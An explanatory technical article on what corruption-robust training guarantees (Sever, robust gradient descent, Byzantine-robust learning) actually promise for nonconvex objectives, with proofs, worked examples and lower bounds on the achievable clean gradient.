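# What corruption-robust guarantees mean for nonconvex training objectives

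## The clean objective, corrupted data and stationary points

Corruption-robust training methods fit a machine-learning model to data that may be partly wrong, and they come with a proof that bounds how much harm the bad data can do. The proof usually assumes that at most a fraction ε of the training data is bad, with no limit on how bad, and its conclusion concerns the parameters the method returns. The errors can be accidental, like mislabelled samples in a biology dataset, or deliberate, as in data poisoning, where an attacker adds fake examples to a training set, for instance by opening fake user accounts. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) designed *Sever*, one of the best-known methods of this kind, with both cases in mind.

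How useful such a proof is depends on the shape of the loss, the function that training is meant to minimize. If the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), a point where its slope is close to zero is close to the best point. Neural networks and many other models have nonconvex losses, with several valleys, ridges and flat spots. For these losses, the usual proof shows only that training reaches a point where the slope is small, which can be excellent or useless.

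### The clean objective and the data received

Write w for the model's parameters, a vector of d numbers, and f(w; z) for the loss of the model on a single example z. In linear regression, z consists of an input x and a target y, and f(w; z) = ½(w·x − y)². The clean objective is the average of this loss over the uncorrupted data distribution D:

F(w) = average of f(w; z) over z drawn from D.

A training algorithm cannot compute F exactly because it has only N examples, not the whole distribution. It can compute only the empirical loss, the average of f(w; z) over those examples. With clean data, this is a good substitute for F. For problems such as linear and logistic regression, the minimiser of the empirical loss lies close to the minimiser of F under suitable assumptions on the data, according to the University of Washington's *Lecture 17* (2025).

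With corrupted data the substitution fails, because the empirical loss now includes the planted examples, and even one of them can be enough to make it fail. In linear regression an example's gradient is x(w·x − y), which an attacker can make arbitrarily large by choosing a huge x or y. The goal is still to make F small, whereas in agnostic learning the model has to fit all the data, noise included, as Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) point out in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*.

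### Three models of corruption

In the strong contamination model, or ε-contamination for short, N clean examples are drawn first. An adversary then inspects them and replaces up to εN of them with arbitrary points. The algorithm receives the resulting dataset with no indication of which points were replaced.

Huber's contamination model, from the 1960s, has a weaker adversary, who can only add examples. Each example comes from D with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from a noise distribution that the adversary chooses without seeing the sample. If one example in a hundred is of a rare but important kind, an adversary with ε = 0.01 can remove all of them under strong contamination but none under Huber's model. Because the strong adversary is more powerful, a proof for the strong model also covers Huber's, but an experiment in which attackers only add points doesn't test the full theorem. The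 experiments in *Sever*, for example, use additions, though its theorems allow replacement.

The third model comes from distributed training. A server sends the current w to n machines, called workers. Each worker computes a gradient (defined below) on its own data and sends it back, and the server combines what it receives into one update. Of the n workers, b are Byzantine, which means they may send any vector, change it at every step, and collude. Proofs commonly assume that Byzantine workers know the full algorithm and every worker's data. The number b must be below n/2, since a dishonest majority could impersonate the honest workers. The clean objective in this setting is the average of the honest workers' losses, as in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026).

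A Byzantine worker is a stronger adversary than a worker with poisoned data. As *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) explains, a poisoned worker still follows the protocol, so it sends a true gradient on some dataset. The Byzantine model includes this case, so a method that tolerates b Byzantine workers also tolerates b workers whose entire datasets an attacker has rewritten.

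### Gradients, curvature and stationary points

The gradient ∇F(w) is the vector of partial derivatives of F at w. It points in the direction F rises fastest, and its length ‖∇F(w)‖ measures how steep the rise is. Gradient descent, the basis of most training algorithms, repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction. The Hessian ∇²F(w) is the d × d matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues measure curvature, and a negative eigenvalue means F bends downward along some direction.

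F is L-smooth if its gradient changes at a limited rate, meaning ‖∇F(w) − ∇F(v)‖ ≤ L‖w − v‖ for all w and v. If F is L-smooth, a gradient step of size 1/L from w lowers F by at least ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2L).

F is convex if its graph never dips below any of its tangents:

F(v) ≥ F(w) + ∇F(w)·(v − w) for all w and v.

If F is convex and its gradient is zero at w, no point has a lower loss than w. If the gradient is small but not zero, the excess loss (the gap between F(w) and the minimum F*) is at most ‖∇F(w)‖ times the distance from w to a minimiser. Neither guarantee holds in general for nonconvex functions.

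A first-order stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero or, in the approximate version that algorithms can reach, where ‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ α for a stated accuracy α. It may be a local minimum or a saddle point, which here means any stationary point from which F decreases in some direction, including the top of a hill. A second-order stationary point also requires the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian to be at least −β, for a second stated accuracy β, so that no direction has strongly negative curvature. Even with α = β = 0, these conditions don't guarantee a local minimum. For example, the function w³ has zero gradient and zero curvature at w = 0 but decreases to the left.

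Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, use a function of a single parameter that serves well as a picture:

F(w) = (w² − 1)²/4.

Its graph looks like a rounded W. The gradient is w³ − w, which is zero at −1, 0 and 1. At ±1 the loss is 0 and the curvature, 3w² − 1, is 2, so these are the global minima. At 0 the loss is 1/4 and the curvature is −1, so this stationary point is the top of the hump. Suppose a training method stops once the gradient has size 0.1 or less. It may stop close to −1 or 1, with a loss under 0.003, or anywhere between about −0.1 and 0.1, with a loss above 0.24. The size of the gradient doesn't distinguish these cases, but the curvature does. With exact gradients this hardly matters, because any small displacement from the top grows and the method moves away. Yin and colleagues show that corrupted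 gradients can keep it there.

### Why the proofs do not promise a global minimum

Nonconvex guarantees cover only stationary points because finding a global minimum is intractable in general, even with uncorrupted data. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (Danilova, Dvurechensky and colleagues, 2020) gives two classical arguments for this.

Finding the minimum value of a polynomial can be as hard as solving a subset-sum problem. Given whole numbers a₁, …, a_d, one can write a degree-four polynomial that is never negative and that equals zero somewhere exactly when the numbers can be given plus and minus signs that make them sum to zero. Deciding whether such signs exist is a form of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. An efficient method for finding the minimum value of every such polynomial would therefore solve every problem in NP efficiently, which almost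 no computer scientist believes is possible.

The other argument needs no complexity theory. If the unit cube in d dimensions is divided into small cells, F can be zero everywhere except in one cell, where it has a dip of depth δ. An algorithm that uses only values and derivatives of F cannot detect the dip until it queries a point in that cell. If F can change at a rate of at most M, the cube can hold (M/2δ)^d cells. For M = 2 and δ = 0.1, that means ten cells in one dimension, ten billion in ten dimensions, and 10¹⁰⁰ in a hundred, while modern models have billions of dimensions, one for each parameter.

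Stationary points are the usual fallback, and they are easy to approximate when F is L-smooth and bounded below by F*. While the gradient is longer than α, each gradient descent step of size 1/L lowers F by at least α²/(2L). Starting from w₀, gradient descent therefore reaches a point with gradient length at most α within about 2L(F(w₀) − F*)/α² steps. The dimension does not appear in this count. *On Approximate Computation of Critical Points* (Ahmadi and Hall, 2026) proves that, for general cubic polynomials, finding even a rough approximation to a stationary point is intractable unless P = NP. The step count does not apply to these cubics because they have no lower bound and their gradients change at an unlimited rate.

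### When a small gradient is enough

Some nonconvex functions have no bad stationary points. The most widely used condition of this sort is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, or PL condition, named after two mathematicians who published it separately in 1963. It requires a constant μ > 0 such that, for every w,

‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(w) − F*).

Dividing by 2μ turns a bound on the gradient into a bound on the excess loss:

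F(w) − F* ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2μ).

Under this condition, every stationary point is a global minimum. Strongly convex functions, which curve upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola, all satisfy it, as do some nonconvex functions. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the example w² + 3 sin²(w), a parabola with ripples, for which μ = 1/32 works. A smaller μ gives a weaker guarantee. A gradient of 0.1 guarantees an excess loss of at most 0.0025 for the plain parabola w², where μ = 2, but only of at most 0.16 for the rippled one. The W-shaped function above fails the condition for every μ, because at w = 0 its gradient is zero and its excess loss is 1/4.

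The PL condition is hard to check. In *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026), Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, whose 2016 article gave the condition its name, list this among the main criticisms of their work. They know of no simple test for it, and the sum of two PL functions need not be PL. This makes the condition difficult to verify for a training objective, which averages many losses, and more difficult under corruption, where it has to hold for a clean objective that nobody observes.

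Another approach uses curvature. A nonconvex objective has a benign landscape if all of its second-order stationary points are global minima. *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing* (W. Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2024) lists matrix completion, phase retrieval and dictionary learning among the problems where researchers have proved this for standard formulations.

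### Robust mean estimation

Nearly all the methods rely on a robust mean estimator. Suppose an adversary has corrupted a fraction ε of a sample under the strong model, and the clean distribution has standard deviation at most σ in every direction. The estimator then returns a vector whose distance from the true mean is of order σ√ε, whatever the dimension. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.1σ, up to a constant factor. Sampling error adds to this. For σ = 1, *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) gives a total error of order √ε + √(d/N) for N samples in d dimensions, so N must still be large compared with d.

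Making the error independent of dimension is the hard part. In d dimensions, a typical clean point lies about σ√d from the mean. An adversary can place all the fake points at that same distance in one common direction. No single fake point looks unusual, but together they shift the average by about εσ√d. Taking the median of each coordinate does not help, as Diakonikolas and Kane explain, because small errors in the d coordinates add up to an error that also grows with √d. The Tukey median, a more refined generalisation of the median, avoids this growth for Gaussian data but is NP-hard to compute. The first efficient estimators with dimension-free error date from 2016, and *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) reports that some now run in nearly linear time.

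No estimator can improve on the order σ√ε under this assumption alone. Suppose one distribution puts all its mass at 0, and another puts mass 1 − ε at 0 and mass ε at σ/√ε. The second has mean σ√ε and standard deviation just under σ. An adversary who controls a fraction ε of the data can make samples from the two look alike, so any estimator must have an error of at least σ√ε/2 on one of them, however much data it has. Stronger assumptions allow a smaller error. For Gaussian data with a known standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the achievable error is of order ε.

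At a fixed w, each clean example z has its own gradient ∇f(w; z), and the mean of these gradients is ∇F(w). Estimating ∇F(w) from corrupted examples is therefore a robust mean estimation problem, where the gradient spread σ bounds the standard deviation of the clean per-example gradients in any direction. Yin and colleagues call such an estimator a Δ-inexact gradient oracle, meaning that its output at each w may be any vector within distance Δ of ∇F(w). Here Δ is of order σ√ε. The w that training visits depend on the corrupted data, so the bound has to hold at all of them at once, not just at a single w fixed in advance.

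Gradient descent still works with such an oracle while the true gradient is large enough. Yin and colleagues show that a step of size 1/L lowers F by at least (‖∇F(w)‖² − Δ²)/(2L), so the loss is sure to fall while the true gradient is longer than Δ. Below that length, the error can cancel the true gradient, and further steps are not guaranteed to lower the loss. The part of an error bound that more training cannot remove, here Δ, is called the error floor. *Sever* filters the data and reaches the same kind of result, a clean gradient of order σ√ε.

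### Five different promises

A claim that a training method is "robust" can mean any of the following about the w that it returns:

- The clean gradient is small: ‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ α.
- The clean objective has no strongly negative curvature at w: the smallest eigenvalue of ∇²F(w) is at least −β.
- The clean loss is near-optimal: F(w) − F* is small.
- The test error is low: the model gets few fresh, clean inputs wrong.
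- The model behaves correctly on inputs that an attacker chooses.

A small gradient implies a near-optimal loss if F is convex and a minimiser is not too far away, or if F satisfies the PL condition. Under PL, the bound on excess loss scales with the squared gradient norm, so a gradient of order σ√ε gives an excess loss of order σ²ε/μ. In a benign landscape, the guarantee requires both a small gradient and the curvature condition, with accuracies α and β fine enough for the problem. Without some such structure, a small gradient does not bound the clean loss.

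A near-minimal loss implies a low test error only if the minimum F* is low. In two-class logistic regression, every misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69, so a clean loss of 0.069 means the test error is at most 10%. If F* is 0.6, even an optimal model can be wrong very often, because no choice of w gives a low loss.

None of the other four implies correct behaviour on inputs an attacker chooses. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) separates untargeted poisoning, which lowers overall accuracy, from targeted poisoning, which causes selected errors. F and the test error are averages over clean data, and an input that makes up a millionth of the distribution adds at most a millionth to the test error. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger planted by the attacker. It may add nothing to the test error, since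 the trigger may never occur in clean data.

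## Sever: a small clean gradient from corrupted data

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that an ordinary training algorithm, combined with a filter that removes suspicious examples, reaches a point where the clean gradient is small, even if the loss is nonconvex. Their method, Sever, runs the filter only after training finishes, then retrains. Earlier that year, Prasad, Suggala and colleagues had instead estimated the gradient robustly at every step of gradient descent (*Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, 2018). Both methods leave an error floor of order σ√ε, up to a logarithmic factor.

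### How Sever filters and retrains

Sever needs a dataset, a training algorithm (the learner) and a value for the gradient spread σ. It repeats four steps:

1. Train on the current examples to get w.
2. Compute each example's gradient ∇f(w; zᵢ) and subtract the average of these gradients from it.
3. Find the direction v in which the centred gradients vary most. Each example's score is the square of its centred gradient's component along v.
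4. If the average score is at most cσ², for a fixed constant c, return w and stop. Otherwise draw a threshold uniformly between 0 and the largest score, remove every example whose score reaches it, and go back to step 1.

In the language of linear algebra, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred gradients. (The published pseudocode compares the sum of the scores with cσ, but the proof needs the average score and σ².)

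The filter searches for a shared direction because planted examples can move w far only if their gradients are large and point roughly the same way. In linear regression, an example scores highly if the model makes a large error on it and its input x has a large component along v. The length of x and the size of the loss may both look normal for such an example.

### The theorem

Theorem 2.1 in the Sever paper assumes that the dataset contains a good set of at least (1 − ε)N examples. This set must have two properties at every w in the domain, which is the closed set of parameter values that training may return:

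- (i) In every direction, the variance of the good examples' gradients is at most σ².
- (ii) The average of the good examples' gradients is within σ√ε of ∇F(w).

Property (i) limits the gradient spread, and property (ii) holds if the sample is large enough. The losses must also be bounded below, and the learner must be γ-approximate, meaning that on any dataset, corrupted or not, it returns a point where the gradient of the average loss has length at most γ.

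Under these assumptions, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns a (γ + O(σ√ε))-approximate critical point of F. ("Critical point" is another name for a stationary point.) If the domain is the whole parameter space, this means that

‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ γ + Cσ√ε,

where C is a constant that does not depend on the dimension. If the domain has a boundary and w lies on it, the bound covers only directions that stay inside. For example, if F(w) = −w and the domain runs from 0 to 1, then w = 1 is a critical point in this sense, although the gradient there has size 1.

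### Why the clean gradient ends up small

Suppose the learner finds an exact stationary point of the corrupted dataset, so γ = 0, and the filter has not removed any clean examples. The gradients of all the examples then average to zero. If the clean gradients average to a vector of length g, the planted gradients must cancel them. Since the planted examples are only a fraction ε of the data, their gradients must average to a vector of length g(1 − ε)/ε in the opposite direction. With ε = 0.01 and g = 1, that length is 99.

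Such a strong pull is easy to detect. Along that direction, the variance of all the gradients is at least

(1 − ε)g² + ε(g(1 − ε)/ε)² = g²(1 − ε)/ε,

which is 99 in the example. The average score is at least as large, because Sever picks the direction of greatest variance. When Sever stops, the average score is at most cσ², and therefore

g ≤ σ√(cε/(1 − ε)).

With the proof's constant c = 12, σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, g is at most about 0.35. By property (ii), the true clean gradient differs from this average by at most another 0.1. An attacker can get past the filter by planting smaller gradients, but those can't cancel a large clean gradient.

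The full proof also accounts for clean examples that the filter removes by mistake. Because the threshold is drawn uniformly at random, an example's chance of removal is proportional to its score. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that whenever the average score exceeds 12σ², the planted examples account for at least half of the total score. Along v, the clean gradients have a variance of at most 2σ² around their own mean, even after some removals. If this mean is within 2σ of the overall mean, the average clean score is at most 2σ² + 4σ² = 6σ², so the planted examples must account for at least half of the total. If the clean mean is further away, the mean of the much smaller planted group must lie much further away on the other side, and the planted examples' squared distances make up most of the total.

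On average, then, each round removes at least as many planted examples as clean ones. The number of planted examples still present plus the number of clean examples removed starts at εN or less, and the expected value of this total never rises. So with probability at least 9/10, the total never exceeds 10εN, in which case Sever removes at most 11εN examples. The argument also needs two-thirds of the dataset to survive, so with these constants it works only for ε up to about 3%.

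When filtering stops, the remaining dataset differs from the full clean set by order εN examples, which are either clean examples that are missing or planted examples that remain. In any direction, the squared gradients of each group sum to at most order Nσ², by property (i) for the clean examples and by the stopping rule for the planted ones. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, k numbers whose squares sum to S have a sum of at most √(kS). With k of order εN, each group's gradients therefore sum to at most order Nσ√ε, which shifts the average by at most order σ√ε. The learner has already reduced the average gradient of the remaining data to γ, so the clean gradient is at most γ plus order σ√ε.

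### Gradient descent with robust gradients

Prasad and colleagues compute a robust mean of the examples' gradients at each step and assume that F is strongly convex. Each step then shrinks the distance to the minimiser by a constant factor until the error in the gradient estimates stops further progress. With unlimited data, their estimator's error is of order σ√(ε log d), and the logarithm comes from the mean estimator they build on. In an appendix, Diakonikolas and colleagues describe a version without the logarithm that also reaches critical points of nonconvex functions.

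If F is nonconvex, the distance to a minimiser need not shrink, but one can follow the value of F instead. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, did this for a Δ-inexact gradient oracle. Let the oracle return ∇F(w) + e, with an error e of length at most Δ, and let the next point be w' = w − (∇F(w) + e)/L. If F is L-smooth, then

F(w') ≤ F(w) + ∇F(w)·(w' − w) + (L/2)‖w' − w‖².

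Substituting for w' − w turns the right-hand side into

F(w) − ‖∇F(w)‖²/L − ∇F(w)·e/L + ‖∇F(w) + e‖²/(2L).

Expanding the last square produces a term +∇F(w)·e/L, which cancels the term with the opposite sign. What remains is the one-step bound from the previous section:

F(w') ≤ F(w) − ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2L) + Δ²/(2L).

Now add up this inequality over T steps from w₀. The intermediate values of F cancel, and the last one cannot be below the minimum F*, so

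average of ‖∇F(w)‖² over the T steps ≤ 2L(F(w₀) − F*)/T + Δ².

At least one visited point has a squared gradient norm no larger than this average. The first term shrinks as T grows, but Δ² does not. If L = 1, F(w₀) − F* = 1 and Δ = 0.1, both terms equal 0.01 after 200 steps, so some visited point has a clean gradient norm of at most about 0.14.

The algorithm can't identify this point exactly because it has only the estimated gradients. Choosing the point with the smallest estimated gradient adds at most 2Δ to the bound, for a total of 0.34 in the example. The last point visited may be worse, since F can rise by up to Δ²/(2L) in a step once the gradient is shorter than Δ.

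The derivation depends on the estimator only through its error Δ, so a more accurate estimator gives a tighter bound. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) repeats the bound for federated learning, where many users' devices train a shared model, and gets a smaller Δ under weaker assumptions.

Since Δ is of order σ√ε, the floor falls slowly as the data gets cleaner. With σ = 1 and the constant factor left out, cutting ε from 0.04 to 0.01 removes three-quarters of the corruption but only halves the floor, from 0.2 to 0.1.

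The two methods differ in how much computation they need. Robust gradient descent runs the mean estimator on the whole dataset at every step, whereas a step of stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train large models, uses only one or a few examples. Sever doesn't change the training procedure and filters only at the end of each run. Its proof allows up to N rounds of retraining, because each round before the last removes at least one example. The University of Washington lecture notes give a bound of order d rounds after some preprocessing, and list as an open question whether polylogarithmically many rounds are always enough. In practice, a few rounds are usually enough.

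### From a small gradient to a small loss

Corollary 2.3 in the Sever paper adds the assumption that F is convex, on a convex domain of radius r. Let w* be a minimiser of F in the domain. The tangent inequality for convex functions, F(w*) ≥ F(w) + ∇F(w)·(w* − w), rearranges to

F(w) − F* ≤ ∇F(w)·(w − w*) ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖ ‖w − w*‖.

The excess loss is therefore of order (γ + σ√ε)r. The domain must be convex so that the line segment from w to w* stays inside it, where the critical-point bound applies.

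The distance factor can make the result much weaker. One of Sever's applications is the support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), where the label y is 1 or −1. Here the search radius is ε^(−1/4), and multiplying it by a gradient bound of order √ε gives an excess loss of order ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.01, with constants left out, the gradient bound is 0.1, the radius is about 3.2 and the excess loss is about 0.32. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so even if the best possible loss were zero, the classifier could get nearly a third of clean inputs wrong and still satisfy a bound of this size.

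Strong convexity removes the distance factor. If F curves upward at a rate of at least μ in every direction, the excess loss is of order (γ² + σ²ε)/μ. With μ = 1, a gradient of norm 0.1 guarantees an excess loss of at most 0.005, provided w is not on the boundary of the domain.

For functions that are convex but not strongly convex, no algorithm can avoid the distance factor in the worst case. *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Gao, Lowy and colleagues, 2024) proves that there are convex problems on a domain of diameter D where every algorithm has an excess loss of at least order Dσ√ε with probability at least 1/2.

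Without convexity, the tangent inequality can be false. For the W-shaped function F(w) = (w² − 1)²/4, the tangent at w = 0 is flat at height 1/4, but the function drops to 0 at w = 1. Multiplying F by 1,000 raises the excess loss at w = 0 to 250 and leaves the gradient there at zero, so no formula based only on the gradient and the distance to a minimiser can bound the excess loss of every nonconvex function. The gradient at w describes the slope only near w, and a nonconvex function, unlike a convex one, can fall more steeply further along a line.

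### What the assumptions require

The value of σ must bound the gradient spread at every w in the domain, including points far from any good model. In linear regression, the spread grows with the distance from w to the true parameter vector w*. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and the target noise has variance 1. The largest variance of the gradients in any direction is then 1 + 2‖w − w*‖². The spread is 1 at w* but about 14 at a distance of 10. For ε = 0.01, this raises the floor from 0.1 to 1.4, again without the constant.

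For strongly convex problems, Diakonikolas and colleagues fix this by running Sever repeatedly, each time on a smaller domain around the previous answer. The fix depends on strong convexity, because without it a small gradient doesn't imply that w is close to w*.

In a nonconvex problem, the domain may also need to be very large. Yin and colleagues require it to contain every point that gradient descent could reach. If the clean gradient never exceeds 1, each of the 200 steps in the example above can be up to 1.1 long, so the gradient estimates must be accurate everywhere within a distance of 220 of the start. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that the spread was small on the datasets they used, but note that real data often has much larger variance in a few directions than in the rest.

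Sever also needs a single good set that works for every w, because it never brings back an example it has removed. Robust gradient descent starts again from the full dataset at each step, so it can rely on a different good set at each w. Gao and colleagues argue that Sever's requirement can be too strong, and they correct an error in the number of examples that Diakonikolas and colleagues had given as sufficient. Let G be the greatest possible distance between a single clean gradient and the mean ∇F(w). The corrected number, up to logarithmic factors, is of order

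dG²/(εσ²) + dG⁴/σ⁴,

while the original had only the first term. If the spread is 1 in every direction, G is at least √d. With d = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and G = √d, the first term is 100 million and the second is a billion. For convex F, Gao and colleagues need only about d/ε examples, or 100,000 here. They achieve this by estimating gradients only on a fine grid of parameter values. If a single clean gradient can be arbitrarily large, as with Gaussian data, G is infinite and the formula for Sever gives no guarantee at all.

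The learner must find a near-critical point on any dataset, including one designed by an attacker. Linear regression has an exact formula that works on any data. For most other models, the learner is some form of gradient descent, and the number of steps it needs grows with the smoothness constant L of the loss it minimises. That loss includes the planted examples, which may have a far larger L than the clean ones. Gao and colleagues point out that, as far as they know, every efficient algorithm for finding critical points needs a smooth objective, so Sever implicitly requires each individual loss to be smooth. Robust gradient descent needs only F itself to be smooth, as long as the gradient estimates are accurate. If the learner stops early, its remaining gradient γ adds to Sever's bound.

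### Experiments on drug and spam data

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a simpler version of Sever, which removes a fixed fraction of the highest-scoring examples for a fixed number of rounds. It has no stopping rule based on σ, so it doesn't certify that the clean gradient is small. They compared it with filters that remove examples with a large loss, a large gradient or an input far from the average, and with RANSAC, which fits many random subsets of the data and keeps the best fit.

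The drug-design test used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, on 3,084 training examples with 410 features each. The attack was designed to make training return w = 0, a model that predicts zero for every input. In its basic form, the planted gradients cancel the clean gradient at w = 0, which makes that point stationary for the corrupted data. With 10% planted examples, Sever had a mean squared test error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 for training on the original data. Most of the other filters did worse than no filter because they removed mainly clean examples. Sever's lead over the best of the other methods was small, and it appeared only once the planted share passed about 5.5%.

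The spam test used a support vector machine on 4,137 training emails from Enron, with 5,116 features each. Without corruption, the test error was 3%. With 1% planted emails, Sever's error under the worst attack was 7.34%, while the other methods had errors of 13.43% to 20.48%. With 3% planted emails, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53% because the model classified some planted emails correctly at first, which gave them a zero gradient and hid them from the filter. Sever could detect them only after it had removed other planted emails and retrained. With three rounds of filtering instead of two, Sever kept the error to 7.4% or less on the six attacks that had caused this problem.

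The theorem covers neither test. The spam dataset has fewer examples than features, and the 10% corruption in the drug test is well above the roughly 3% that the proof allows. The results are evidence that the filter is useful in practice, but they do not check the size of the bound.

Prasad and colleagues tested robust gradient descent on photographs of faces with blocks covering parts of the image. Their method reconstructed each face as a combination of 20 basis images and treated the covered pixels as corrupted data. Its typical error per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09. Ordinary least squares had an error of 0.21, and the best possible reconstruction from the same basis had 0.05.

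Ridge regression, the support vector machine and the face model are all linear models with convex losses, so a small clean gradient limits their excess loss. None of these experiments tests the nonconvex claim. Neither group trained a neural network, which can have a high test error even when the clean gradient is small.

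## How small the clean gradient can be made

Sever and robust gradient descent both reduce the clean gradient to order σ√ε. No method can improve on that order under the same assumptions, because the corrupted data does not contain enough information. If the gradients have lighter tails, a smaller order is possible in principle, but fast algorithms often can't achieve it. A separate limit applies to algorithms that have access only to inexact gradients.

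### Two clean distributions that look the same

A model with a single parameter w and the loss f(w; z) = ½(w − z)² has gradient w − z on each example, so the clean gradient is w minus the mean of z. The two distributions that limit robust mean estimation therefore limit training too. Under A, z is always 0. Under B, z is σ/√ε with probability ε and otherwise 0, so its mean is σ√ε. For σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, one example in a hundred under B has the value 10, and the mean is 0.1.

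If the clean data comes from B, the adversary changes every far value to 0. The algorithm then receives nothing but zeros, exactly as it would under A with no corruption. (The number of far values varies from sample to sample and exceeds εN about half the time. If their probability is slightly below ε, the adversary's budget almost always suffices for large N, and the result barely changes.)

If the algorithm returns w, the clean gradient there is w under A and w − σ√ε under B. These differ by σ√ε, so at least one has size σ√ε/2 or more. In the example, the best answer is w = 0.05, which leaves a clean gradient of size 0.05 in both cases. More data or computing power doesn't help, because the two datasets are identical. Choosing w at random doesn't help either, because for at least one of the two distributions, the clean gradient still has size σ√ε/2 or more with probability at least 1/2.

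The adversary can do slightly better by corrupting the data in both cases. Let the far value be σ/√(2ε), with probability 2ε under B. Under A, the adversary moves a fraction ε of the examples to the far value, and under B it moves half of the far examples to 0. Both datasets then have a fraction ε of far examples, while the clean means differ by σ√(2ε). This raises the lower bound to about 0.71σ√ε. For σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is 0.07, while the simplified argument for Sever gave an upper bound of about 0.45. Better algorithms or proofs could narrow this gap, but they can't improve on the order √ε.

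The loss in this example is convex, so nonconvexity does not cause the floor, but it does affect how much excess loss a small gradient allows. Here, a clean gradient of 0.05 means an excess loss of only 0.00125. Without convexity, a gradient of that size can leave an excess loss of nearly 1/4, as it does near the top of the W-shaped function's hump. Gao and colleagues use the same kind of construction to get their lower bound on excess loss, with the linear loss −wz for w between −D and D. Suppose the far value is σ/√ε under one distribution and −σ/√ε under the other. The clean loss then slopes down to the right in one case and to the left in the other, so every w has an excess loss of at least Dσ√ε in at least one of them. This mirror-image pair repairs the published proof, which uses a pair that includes a distribution whose clean loss is flat, so always answering w = D would be optimal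 for both.

### Lighter tails and a lower floor

The construction needs rare clean examples with very large gradients, which are ten standard deviations from the mean in the worked example. A bound on the spread allows such gradients, but a stronger assumption can rule them out. Suppose that in every direction, the average p-th power of the distance from the mean is at most νᵖ, for some p ≥ 2. A fraction ε of the examples can then lie no further out than about ν/ε^(1/p), which limits the difference between the means to order νε^(1−1/p). *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* gives this as the best possible corruption error for every such p. With ν = 1 and ε = 0.01, νε^(1−1/p) is 0.1 for p = 2, 0.032 for p = 4 and 0.016 for p = 10.

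A distribution is sub-Gaussian if its tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's in every direction. All its moments are finite, but ν may grow in proportion to √p. The expression √p·ε^(1−1/p) is smallest at p = 2 ln(1/ε), about 9 for ε = 0.01, where it is of order ε√(ln(1/ε)). Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, prove that no estimator can do better for sub-Gaussian distributions in general, even in one dimension. For example, an adversary can remove the top 1% of a standard Gaussian sample. The removed values average about 2.7, so the mean falls by about 0.027. The remaining data look like a clean sample from a sub-Gaussian distribution with a shorter upper tail.

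If the algorithm knows that the clean gradients are exactly Gaussian with a known covariance, it can detect an adversary that removes the tail, and the floor falls to order ε. Two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and means δσ apart differ in about 0.4δ of their probability mass, so an adversary can hide a difference in means of about 2.5σε. The clean gradient is then at least about 1.25σε in one of the two cases. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the floor is 0.0125 for Gaussian gradients and 0.05 when only the spread is bounded. At ε = 0.0001, the floors are 0.000125 and 0.005, a ratio of forty. The logarithm in the sub-Gaussian rate matters far less, because √(ln(1/ε)) is about 2 at ε = 0.01 and still under 4 at ε = 0.000001.

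Training gradients need not be sub-Gaussian, even for simple models. In linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noise, each gradient is a product of two Gaussian quantities, so its tails are heavier than a Gaussian's. Here ν grows in proportion to p, and the same calculation gives a floor of order ε ln(1/ε), which is about 0.046 for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants.

The shape of the tails matters even more when almost half the data is corrupt. For Gaussian data, *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of order σε√(ln(1/(1 − 2ε))). Ignoring constants, this bound grows only from about σ at ε = 0.49 to 1.5σ at ε = 0.4999. The lower bound is much higher for methods that use only a bound on the covariance. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) constructs a Gaussian and another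 distribution of bounded covariance that are 2ε apart in probability mass but have means √(1/(1 − 2ε)) apart. The distance between the means is about 7 at ε = 0.49 and 71 at ε = 0.4999.

### What fast algorithms can reach

The lower floors above are the best an algorithm with unlimited running time can achieve. The fast filters behind Sever and robust gradient descent usually stay at order √ε, even if the clean gradients are sub-Gaussian. These filters detect directions with too much variance, but they run without knowledge of the clean gradients' variance in each direction.

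Suppose the clean gradients have a standard deviation of at most 1, and a fraction ε of planted gradients all lie at distance s from the clean mean in the same direction. The planted gradients shift the mean by about εs and add about εs² to the variance. If the filter is given only the bound of 1 on the clean variance, and the clean variance in that direction is small, the adversary can add nearly 1 to it undetected. This allows s to be about 1/√ε, which shifts the mean by about √ε. A filter given the exact covariance can detect extra variance of order ε ln(1/ε). This limits s to order √(ln(1/ε)) and the shift to order ε√(ln(1/ε)), which is optimal for sub-Gaussian data.

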